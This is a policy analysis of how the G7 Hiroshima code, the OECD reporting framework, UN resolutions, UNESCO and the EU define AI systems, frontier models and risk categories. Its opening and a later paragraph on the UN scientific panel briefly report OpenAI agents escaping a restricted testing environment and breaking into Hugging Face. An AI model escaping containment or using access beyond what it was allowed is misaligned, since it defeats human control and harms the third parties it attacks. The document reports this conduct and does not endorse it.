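The law may also limit what the office can do. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the Act covered the incident. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, but the Commission's guidelines suggest that such testing is covered if the company later sells the model. They start a model's life cycle at its main pre-training run and require the developer to manage systemic risk from then on.

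## The G7's "advanced AI systems"

The G7's October 2023 guidance gives developers no numerical threshold to check their systems against. The EU's law, which was finished later and covers many of the same developers, sets a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute, though that number may be out of date.

The guidance came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which G7 leaders started at their May 2023 summit in Japan in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. It consists mainly of 11 guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct that explains how developers can apply them.

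### A description by example

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", which include "the most advanced foundation models" and generative AI systems. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, much like what the EU calls a general-purpose model.

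This phrase gives examples but no test for which systems count. It doesn't mention training compute, benchmark results or numbers of users, and "including" leaves room for other kinds of system. It also doesn't specify what a system has to be more advanced than. The lab that plans to train a model with 70 billion parameters could reasonably conclude that the code doesn't apply if it compares the model with the best in the world, or that the code does apply if it compares the model with most of the software in use today.

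The G7's wording varies. The code sometimes shortens its phrase to "advanced AI systems", which sounds much broader without the word "most". In a statement on the same day, 30 October 2023, G7 leaders referred to advanced AI systems, "in particular, foundation models and generative AI". A small image generator that runs on a phone fits the leaders' description because it is generative AI, but it fits the code's full description only if it is among the most advanced systems of its kind.

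The code also treats a foundation model as a type of system, while the OECD and the EU treat a model as a component of one. The code's usage is untidy but useful, because a company that only trains models can't argue that it has no system for the code to cover.

The code has no exclusions for military use or research. Exclusions matter less in a voluntary text, because an army or a laboratory can choose not to follow it. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse the code.

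### Seven risks and no scale

Under the code's first action, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, partly by testing it before release. They commit to paying attention to seven kinds of risk "as appropriate":

- **Weapons:** the system makes it easier to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for people who don't work for a state.
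- **Cyberattack:** the system can help find or exploit flaws in software.
- **Health and safety:** the system causes harm through its interactions or its use of tools, for example by controlling physical equipment or interfering with critical infrastructure.
- **Self-replication:** a model makes copies of itself or trains other models.
- **Harm to society and individuals:** the system discriminates, or leads to breaches of privacy law or other laws.
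- **Threats to democratic values and human rights:** the system helps to spread disinformation, for example.
- **Chain reactions:** one event sets off others that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity.

Some of these risks depend on what a model can do, and others on how people use it. Only a very capable model could train its own successor, but even simple software can discriminate, so the list can't be used to identify advanced systems. It also covers more than the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, which do not include discrimination.

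The list doesn't sort systems into classes either. Suppose the lab's tests show that its model can find unknown flaws in hospital software. That result could support a decision to place the model in the EU law's systemic-risk category, but it wouldn't change the model's status under the G7 code. Under the code, the lab should take measures "commensurate to the risks", and it decides what those measures are. The G7 also notes that cyber capabilities can be useful for defence, so a developer might have good reason to keep them.

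The G7 said that testing and other measures should ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", and that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. It defined neither term, nor the "systemic risks" it urged developers to address. The EU later defined systemic risk in its law.

### From developers to everyone

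On 1 December 2023, G7 digital ministers extended the 11 principles to all "AI actors", including organisations that only supply or use advanced systems. They added a twelfth principle, that these actors should improve their own and other people's understanding of AI and share information about new risks. They also made clear that people who use open-source advanced AI are not exempt.

The code is still for developers. But an employer that ranks job applicants with a chatbot should now follow the principles where they are relevant, in proportion to its role and the system's risk. The ministers recognised that only a developer can carry out some of the principles. The principles now apply to many more organisations, but it is no clearer which products they cover because the ministers did not define "advanced AI systems".

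### The reporting framework

Since February 2025, the OECD has run a scheme through which organisations publish reports on how they follow the code. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions. The first was how the organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", so the OECD was asking organisations to define a term that the G7 had left open. None of the questions required an organisation to show that its systems were advanced.

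The OECD launched a second version, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, in May 2026, with more multiple-choice questions. Organisations first tick their role: model developer, application developer, deployer or "other". They can then indicate whether they have their own list of risk types, follow an outside standard, or require extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

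Another question is about the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable". The OECD accepts thresholds based on a model's capabilities, such as its ability to help with a biological weapon, or on the severity of harm. An organisation with no formal thresholds can instead describe how it makes decisions.

Who may report depends more on location than on technology. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study of the scheme's first year, that an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI or a place that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation. China is in none of these groups, so a Chinese developer can't report, however advanced its models are. An organisation must also develop or deploy advanced AI systems, but according to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD defines these in essentially the same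 way as any AI system, which would mean that a company with a spam filter meets this requirement.

Nobody checks whether an organisation is right to consider itself covered. Under rules that the OECD published during the pilot of the second version, its staff confirm that the organisation is in an eligible place, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the answers. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information, acting inconsistently with its report or going more than a year without a new one, but not because its systems are not advanced enough.

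### Who has reported

At the end of November 2026, the OECD listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The organisations that reported in both years include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the Indian IT company Infosys, several Japanese electronics and telecoms companies, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The newcomers in 2026 include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and the advertising company Criteo.

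Bogen and colleagues examined the first 24 reports. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees and three from organisations with fewer than ten. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. If "advanced AI systems" applied only to frontier companies, the list would be much shorter and contain very few deployers.

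Some leading developers are missing from the list of reports. Neither Meta nor the French company Mistral AI appears on it, although both sat on the task force that helped to design the scheme, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Mistral was one of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the second version when the OECD (2026) launched it. Six months later, about 20 of them had done so. The others may still report, since there is no final deadline, but the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimated that the original questionnaire took only three to four hours.

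### How filers set their own thresholds

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes two ways of grading risk. The first scores a model's capabilities. A model with a "High" score needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI can release it, and a model with a "Critical" score needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. The second classifies risks as acceptable, needing mitigation or unacceptable, based on how likely they are and how much they would affect users, the public and OpenAI.

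A report with the same title by Fayston Preparatory School (2025) defines unreasonable risks as "unacceptable threats to student safety, institutional credibility, or public trust". This mostly replaces one undefined word, "unreasonable", with another, "unacceptable", but it does identify what the school wants to protect. The report has a single author, who does not train foundation models and had designed a set of rules for AI in schools that no school had yet used.

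If a tutoring chatbot revealed pupils' grades to their classmates, the school could call the risk unreasonable because parents would lose trust in it. The leak would not change the capability score of the OpenAI model inside the chatbot, although OpenAI might record a privacy risk under its other method. A model that could help to make a nerve agent might receive a "High" score even if it had never harmed a pupil. Both organisations have answered the OECD's question properly, but readers can't use the answers to compare the risks of their systems.

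The school and OpenAI also use "systemic" differently. For the school, systemic risks are failures of governance, such as poor oversight by its leaders. OpenAI answered the question on systemic risks by describing its work on child protection, elections and partnerships with governments.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic referred readers to its website for how it tests whether a system is ready to move beyond development. This saves the company from writing everything twice, but readers who want to compare it with OpenAI have to look up the details there.

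### Is a loose term good enough?

The G7's term "most advanced" doesn't need updating as AI improves, because it refers to better systems as they appear. The EU's law, by contrast, uses a compute threshold, and within two years governments and experts were pressing for a new one. The G7 does not seem to have changed its code since 2023, and the OECD could add questions about AI agents in 2026 without reopening it. But the term has lasted partly because it is imprecise. A system that was among the most advanced in 2023 is unlikely to be one now, and its developer can't tell whether the code still applies to it.

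A loose term also encourages participation. Bogen and colleagues call the scheme's flexibility "both an asset and an obstacle". Organisations of very different sizes can take part, and those with less developed procedures may improve them to have something to report. Governments have also found the process easy to support, and 57 countries and one region had joined its Friends Group by January 2026. But readers struggle to compare the reports, which range from 9 to 60 pages and may describe one model or a whole company.

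The main objection is that participation is open to anyone and voluntary. Open participation seems fairly harmless. A school's report does not make OpenAI's any worse, and the OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. A customer might still assume that a listed company has passed some kind of check.

The second half is more serious, although a precise definition alone would not solve it. Mistral could ignore a voluntary code with a compute threshold as easily as one without. But with a threshold, outsiders could work out which companies ought to report and ask the missing ones why they had not. At present, outsiders can't tell whether a company that is not on the list is refusing to take part, is preparing a report or believes its systems are not advanced.

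### What the G7 has called AI since

Later G7 texts do not settle the matter. They use several other terms and define none of them.

| G7 text | Date | Terms for the AI it discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement, Kananaskis | June 2025 | "AI" |
| Ministers' declaration, Montréal | December 2025 | "AI" and "AI systems", with "advanced AI systems" only for the reporting framework |
| Ministers' declaration, Paris | May 2026 | "AI systems and models", "advanced AI" |
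| Leaders' statement on growth, Evian | June 2026 | "frontier artificial intelligence models" |

The change in vocabulary follows a change in priorities. At Kananaskis, Canada, G7 leaders wanted governments and small businesses to adopt AI faster, and had little reason to single out the most capable systems. In Montréal six months later, G7 ministers still focused mainly on adoption. They valued the reporting framework because it could help users trust AI.

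By May 2026, G7 ministers were again naming particular dangers, recognising that criminals and other malicious actors could misuse AI systems and models for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Unlike the 2023 code, their declaration did not mention nuclear weapons in this context. The ministers also planned discussions on how to make methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare.

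The leaders met at Evian in France the following month, days after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models on national security grounds. Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session on access to frontier models and the security threats from AI.

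The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) cites the rapid progress of frontier models. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, and a group of cyber experts to share information and identify good practice. The leaders do not specify which models they mean, so the experts will have to decide which ones to cover.

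## The United Nations and UNESCO texts

The UN General Assembly has adopted several resolutions on AI without defining it. Its main resolutions do specify whether they concern civilian or military AI. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, describes AI but deliberately does not define it. None of these texts is binding, and none has a category for general-purpose or frontier models.

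### Civilian AI, from pre-design to decommissioning

UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), covers AI systems "in the non-military domain". It describes them by the stages of their life cycle: pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning.

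Because this list of stages includes sale and procurement, the resolution covers a ministry that buys a chatbot as well as the company that built it. But the list doesn't help anyone decide whether a product is AI, since a payroll program with fixed rules also goes through design, testing, sale and retirement.

The Assembly did define "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" as systems that are reliable, explainable and inclusive and that respect privacy and human rights, among other qualities. These qualities are goals rather than criteria for deciding what counts as AI. A chatbot that ranks women below equally qualified men does not meet these goals, but it is still an AI system, and the resolution's passages on risk apply to it.

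The Assembly also left "non-military" undefined. The resolution's scope clause doesn't mention national security, whereas the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act both have exclusions for it. The resolution therefore seems to cover a civilian intelligence service that tracks people with facial recognition, although the other two texts might not.

The resolution attributes risk mainly to people's "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment or use of AI, for example without adequate safeguards. The possible harms include discrimination, accidents, loss of privacy and less trustworthy information. They also include slower progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and a wider digital gap between countries. The Assembly is as concerned about countries lacking AI as about AI causing harm. It is a problem under the resolution, for example,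 if clinics in a poor country can't get a diagnostic tool that works well elsewhere.

The Assembly encouraged governments to promote ways of identifying, classifying and testing for risks before deployment, in line with their own priorities, but did not sort systems into risk classes itself. The closest it came to a banned category was a call to stop using systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. It did not explain which risks are undue, so one government could stop using a system that another kept, and both could claim to follow the resolution.

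A more specific passage on automated decisions promotes notice, explanation and human oversight for systems that "make or support decisions impacting end-users". When an employer uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, the end-user is arguably the employer, not the applicant. The passage covers the applicant more clearly where it mentions redress for people "adversely impacted by automated decisions", but it limits that redress to "where appropriate and relevant".

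### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

In September 2024 world leaders agreed the Pact for the Future and, as an annex to it, the Global Digital Compact. They decided in the Pact to keep assessing the risks of military AI, and in the Compact, where they dealt with civilian AI, to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

The UN General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It restricted them to the non-military domain and added that their activities "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The added words clarify the limits for products that have both civilian and military customers. If an army uses a commercial language model to schedule vehicle repairs, the panel can study the model but apparently not the army's use of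 it.

The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so they can describe how scientists use a term but can hardly tell governments to put it into law. The dialogue brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year. Its topics include safe AI systems, human rights, human oversight and open AI models. Resolution 79/325 defines none of these terms and doesn't mention frontier or general-purpose models.

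The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) followed the restriction closely. It left out military AI, autonomous weapons and the military aspects of malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, but it did consider whether AI could help private groups make biological weapons. If the same model could help both a terrorist group and an army design a pathogen, the panel could assess only the terrorist group's use.

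### Separate resolutions for military AI

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), covers only military AI, which the earlier resolution 78/265 excludes.

| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 79/239 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 24 December 2024 |
| Object | "artificial intelligence systems" | "artificial intelligence capabilities" and the systems they enable |
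| Domain | Non-military | Military |
| Life cycle | 11 stages | The same 11 stages |
| What it promotes | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" systems | "Responsible application", which includes accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| Main risks | Discrimination, loss of privacy, accidents, slower development, wider digital divides | Arms races, miscalculation, escalation, a lower threshold for conflict, spread to armed groups |

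The two resolutions use the same life cycle but apply it to different things. The military resolution covers AI capabilities and the systems they enable. If an army adds image recognition to a drone, the software is the capability and the drone is the system it enables, so the resolution covers the combination whether or not anyone would call the drone an AI system. This suits military equipment, in which AI is often one part of a much older machine.

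The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, describes AI broadly as systems "designed and trained" to learn, solve problems and perform tasks that people consider to require something like human intelligence. Read literally, "trained" would exclude Deep Blue, the chess computer that the OECD counts as AI, because engineers wrote most of its rules by hand. But UNODA offers this description as background for readers, and no state has agreed to it.

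The follow-up to resolution 79/239 was more contentious. On 6 November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 166 to five, with five abstentions, to approve the text that became resolution 80/58. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States had supported the 2024 text.

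The new text repeats the earlier call for national, regional and global efforts on military AI, and adds a three-day meeting of states in 2026. The US delegation objected that it could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. A clearer definition of AI would not have answered this objection, because it concerned where the talks might lead.

On the same day, the committee voted 115 to eight, with 44 abstentions, to approve a resolution on AI in the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons. Klare says it calls on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the weapons. The resolution is much narrower than the general text and received much less support.

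### UNESCO's description of AI

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 23 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The Recommendation gives no single definition of AI, on the grounds that it would have to change with the technology. It aims to address the features of AI that matter most for ethics.

The Recommendation instead treats AI systems as systems that can process data and information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, typically including reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. Whether a system fits this description depends largely on what the observer considers intelligent. For example, people were once struck by machines that could read printed text aloud, but now find them ordinary.

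A more technical passage follows, and *Lineage Entries*, by Custis, Walker and colleagues, reproduces part of it. The passage describes AI systems as "information-processing technologies that integrate models and algorithms" to produce a capacity to learn and to perform cognitive tasks. They work by modelling knowledge, exploiting data and calculating correlations. Custis sees this as expanding the OECD's 2019 definition, because it adds the means and methods a system uses.

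The added detail affects borderline cases. The bank's loan formula, whose status under the EU's AI Act is uncertain, fits UNESCO's description fairly easily because a computer found its weights by calculating how missed payments and income relate to default. The payroll program fits badly because it does not learn or calculate correlations. But the Recommendation has no penalties, so neither company has much reason to dispute the result.

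UNESCO deals with risk mainly through ethical impact assessment. The Recommendation asks governments to introduce assessments that identify an AI system's benefits and risks and set out how to prevent, reduce and monitor the risks. The assessments should consider human rights, particularly those of vulnerable people, as well as labour rights, the environment and wider social effects.

Suppose a city wants to buy software that decides who gets help with housing. An assessment would cover who might wrongly lose that help, whether they could challenge the decision and whether the software disadvantages any group. It would cover the same points whether the software used a simple formula or a frontier model. The city would have no list of high-risk uses to check first, and no level of capability would make the assessment compulsory.

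Under the Recommendation, some limits apply regardless of any assessment. Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions to AI.

In resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly took note of the Recommendation and its ethical impact assessment but did not adopt UNESCO's description of AI.

### Words for the most capable systems

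Resolution 78/265 mentions two kinds of AI that are closer to the frontier. It refers to "large language models" when promoting linguistic diversity in training data, and to "advanced artificial intelligence systems" when encouraging organisations to share information about benefits and risks. The Assembly defined neither term and attached no separate duties to either.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes AI more precisely in its July 2026 report. It calls AI a "moving target" because the word has referred in turn to hand-written rules, machine learning, generative AI and agents. Like the OECD, the panel describes AI systems as inferring from inputs how to generate outputs, with varying autonomy and adaptiveness. But it adds "actions" to the usual list of outputs, which covers what agents do, and leaves out the OECD's reference to objectives.

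The panel focuses mainly on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks or adapt to them. It contrasts these with task-specific systems, which it considers easier to govern where mistakes have serious consequences. Regulators already know how to approve a tool that only detects eye disease. A general chatbot is harder to govern because people ask it about their health whether or not anyone has approved it for that use. According to the panel, about one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness.

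The panel uses "frontier" to mean the most capable models, without setting a threshold of compute or performance. It reports that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds, and that nobody outside the companies verifies these thresholds.

The panel also argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and environment, rather than the model alone. A model that seems safe in a chat window may be dangerous once a company gives it access to a bank account and a command line. This argument is hard to reconcile with the EU's rules on systemic risk, which classify a model largely by the compute used to train it. But a regulator that waited for the finished system would lose the early warning that a compute threshold gives.

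In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel concluded in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that the challenge for governments is moving from models to agents. The brief defines loss of control much as the EU's Code of Practice does, but applies the term to autonomous AI systems rather than to models.

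These descriptions are useful, but they are not UN definitions. The report represents a broad consensus among the panel's members, who do not speak for the UN or any government.

### What the first global dialogue was about

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

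UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence by calling for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. The UN's record of the speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, does not specify which systems he meant by "frontier".

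He also singled out AI for reasons other than frontier capability. His proposed pledge on child safety would cover "any system a child can reach", which includes a cheap toy with a small language model inside. He wanted humans to make every high-stakes decision in areas such as justice, healthcare and policing, whatever software advises them. In one speech, he therefore described AI of concern by its capability, by who is exposed to it and by its use. Each description suits the problem he had in mind, but a legislature would need three different scope clauses to put them into law.

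Guterres also acknowledged to delegates that the dialogue was limited to civilian AI, but said that AI "does not respect that line", because armies use the same models and chips.

The dialogue's two co-chairs did not adopt his emphasis on frontier systems in their main conclusions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of the four singles out frontier or general-purpose models. Many of the participating countries don't develop such models and may reasonably care more about access to computing power and skills.

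### A framework within a year

At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate "powerful AI systems" and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

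Neither report contains a test for which systems are "powerful". Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told reporters that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier AI models under human control. The difference between "systems" and "models" could matter in a negotiation, because rules for models would apply mainly to the few companies that train them, while rules for systems could also apply to the thousands of firms that build products on those models.

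It is also unclear whether the framework would cover military AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that Guterres called in Barbados for action against weapons that make their own decisions. The next day he told the UN Security Council that states should use the panel and the dialogue to agree on baselines for "frontier AI systems" and to work towards the framework. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he listed AI on the battlefield first among the dangers in that speech. But under resolution 79/325, the panel and the dialogue cannot deal with military AI. If states negotiate the framework there, they will have to leave military AI out unless the Assembly changes the resolution's terms.

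### Doing without a definition

There are good reasons to leave AI undefined in texts like these. UNESCO reasoned that any definition would soon need revision, and the OECD did rewrite its own after four and a half years. Leaving the term undefined also makes it easier for 193 states to agree.

A vague definition of AI does little harm when a text only states general principles. In resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. International law also applies to missiles without AI, so a military would gain nothing by arguing that a missile's software is too simple to count as AI. A government that wants to help its schools use AI also doesn't need to settle whether a spelling checker counts.

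A term as vague as "powerful" becomes a problem when states want to do something more specific, such as require testing, because the rules must specify what to test. Suppose the framework required independent tests of powerful systems before release. A company with a model slightly weaker than the best wouldn't know whether it had to submit the model, and an inspector wouldn't know whether the company had broken the rules by not doing so.

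Shared incident reporting has the same weakness, because nobody could compare totals from countries that count different systems. Until governments agree on a category, companies use their own thresholds to decide which models receive special treatment.

States could avoid much of this difficulty by defining only the systems they want to test and leaving "AI" itself undefined. They could define those systems perhaps by their performance on agreed evaluations, with a procedure for updating the list. The panel could supply evidence for these definitions, but its mandate would leave the choice of a threshold to governments.

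The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Under resolution 79/325, the dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments to find common ground on priorities for international AI governance. The resolution doesn't require agreement on which AI systems those priorities concern.

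## Whether the definitions are converging

The OECD, the EU and the Council of Europe define an AI system in nearly the same words, but the table shows that little of this agreement extends to models and risk. The UN has not agreed on a definition of AI.

| | OECD | G7 | United Nations | EU | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object defined | AI system | None, only examples of "advanced AI systems" | None, though UNESCO describes AI systems | AI system, general-purpose AI model | AI system |
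| OECD wording | The source | No | No, though the scientific panel's description is close | Nearly all of it | Nearly word for word |
| Category for models | None | "Most advanced foundation models", with no test | None | General-purpose models, and those with systemic risk | None |
| What makes AI risky | Possible harm in context, with no levels | Seven kinds of risk, with no scale | Improper or malicious design or use; for military AI, also escalation and arms races | Listed uses, banned practices and safety functions; for models, high-impact capabilities | Potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
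| Who classifies | Organisations judge their own risks | Companies | Governments | Lawmakers and the Commission, with providers assessing their own products | Each party |
| Exclusions | None | None | Military AI from the civilian texts, and civilian AI from the military ones | Purely military or security uses, most research before release, personal use | Defence, most research before release and, if a party chooses, national security |

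### One sentence in three texts

The case for convergence is strongest for the definition of "AI system", because the EU gave up a different definition in favour of the OECD's. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to define AI as software built with techniques on an official list, which it would update as the technology changed. Many people considered this approach too broad, and Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025), in *Regulating AI from Europe*, describe how lawmakers dropped it and returned to the OECD's wording. They find that the final definition matches the Council of Europe's in substance. The official commentaries on the two texts use the same phrase to exclude software that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

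The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) says the two definitions are "fully aligned" because both come from the OECD's, and that this ensures a common understanding of which technologies count as AI. The Commission had a reason to stress this, because it wanted the EU to ratify the convention without its member states and its legal argument depended on a large overlap between the convention and EU law. The definitions do share an origin, but authorities may still apply them to different products.

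### The spread to national laws and standards

The OECD's wording has also spread beyond the five bodies. In January 2021 the US Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, whose definition of AI closely follows the OECD's 2019 wording. Custis and colleagues report that Presidents Biden and Trump later added the Act's definition to six executive orders. Sun and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST adapted the definition in its January 2023 risk management framework from the OECD and an international technical standard. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination that uses most of the OECD's 2023 wording, although the state later postponed the law.

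These laws don't all use the same definition, because the OECD revised its definition after Congress had copied it. The 2021 US law still refers to "human-defined objectives" and does not list content among AI's outputs. Nathan Walker, one of Custis's co-authors, thinks the law can cover generative AI anyway, but that someone could read it differently. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office refers to a different definition, from an older defence law.

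The EU's AI Act takes "infers" from the OECD's 2023 text but keeps the older phrase "operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD had removed that wording because people might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time. The difference is unlikely to decide many cases.

### The same words with different readings

Official explanations of the shared sentence cause more problems than its wording. A traditional weather forecasting program, for example, applies equations from physics to temperatures and wind speeds. Margaret Mitchell, another contributor to the collection by Custis and colleagues, points out that few people would call this AI, yet it fits the OECD's definition because it turns inputs into predictions that influence what people wear and when farmers plant. Under the commentaries on the AI Act and the convention, the program is arguably not AI, because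 people wrote all the equations.

Mitchell also thinks the word "infers" excludes systems that people usually call AI, including Deep Blue, the chess computer that the OECD uses as an example of AI. If a specialist and the organisation that wrote the definition disagree about its most important word, a national regulator could easily interpret it in a third way.

The European Commission's guidelines can be read as excluding logistic regression from the AI Act, but the OECD and the Council of Europe have no such exclusion. If Canada ratifies the Council of Europe's convention, a bank there might have to treat a loan formula based on logistic regression as an AI system, while a bank in France could treat the same formula as ordinary statistics.

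Officials consult one another's explanations. The Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, part of a handbook, bases its definitions on the convention, the OECD's memorandum and the European Commission's guidelines. But no single body can settle disagreements among these three texts.

The texts have converged on the wording of the definition of an AI system and on clear cases, such as a chatbot or a payroll program with fixed rules, but not on the borderline cases where companies most need an answer.

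### Models

More governments now single out the most capable models. The G7 did so in 2023 and the EU in 2024. California followed in September 2025 and New York in December, with a law whose text is nearly identical to California's, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Several governments have also chosen training compute as the measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act and 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

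California's law also uses 10^26, so a model can be in the strictest category in one jurisdiction but not another. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is well above the EU's threshold, but Meta trained it with less than half the compute that California requires for a "frontier model".

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU. Three-quarters of the binding texts they found do not define general-purpose AI. Definitions are more common in guidance and strategy documents, where a vague term has few consequences. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments "converge on form, but diverge on force". Their sample excludes the United States and China,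 so it is better evidence about governments that import frontier models than about those that could regulate the developers directly.

The G7 countries also agree more on what AI developers should do than on which developers they mean. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) compares the G7 code with policies in Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. It finds a large overlap in what developers are expected to do, but no clear criteria for an "advanced AI system". The criteria could be training compute, the size and quality of the training data, or the kinds of input and output a system handles. The paper recommends a shared glossary and suggests that the G7 could borrow from the EU's categories.

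Even an ordinary AI model has no stable definition. Sun and colleagues report that the OECD described a model in 2022 as a representation of a system's surroundings, and in 2024 as a core component that a system uses to produce outputs. In a chess program, the first description fits the part that predicts how the board will look after a move. The second can also cover the part that chooses the move. Sun and colleagues count five different descriptions in the OECD's 2024 memorandum alone.

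The five bodies are increasingly interested in powerful models, but their definitions of models are not converging. Only the EU has a legal definition of a general-purpose model, and the other four have not adopted it.

### Risk

Governments agree more about the worst things AI could do than about how to classify it. The G7's code and the EU's Code of Practice both list cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the EU's adds loss of control. California's law covers the same dangers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds close parallels to these risks in a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee. This overlap is good evidence that the list reflects more than a shared outlook among Western governments.

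There is also broad support for matching rules to potential harm. But according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major framework specifies in measurable terms how much risk is acceptable. Two governments could both worry that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, yet define a dangerous model differently. One might act if the model helps a trained biologist work slightly faster, and the other only if it enables a beginner to make a weapon.

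The EU and the Council of Europe both call their approach risk-based, but Presno Linera and Meuwese show that the two bodies mean different things by the term. The EU fixes categories in advance because companies need to know which requirements apply before they sell a product. The drafters of the Council of Europe's convention did not face this constraint and left governments to assess risks in context.

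*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the EU's fixed risk categories as the result of an abstract assessment by lawmakers and the Commission, who have published no specific method for calculating risk. Another government could copy the EU's list, but it could not repeat the assessment to check whether the list suited its own population.

The EU and the Council of Europe moved further apart on how to classify AI risks as they settled on the same definition of an AI system. Stoyanova notes that a June 2022 draft of the convention had separate rules for "significant" and "unacceptable" levels of risk. Negotiators had removed these levels by January 2023.

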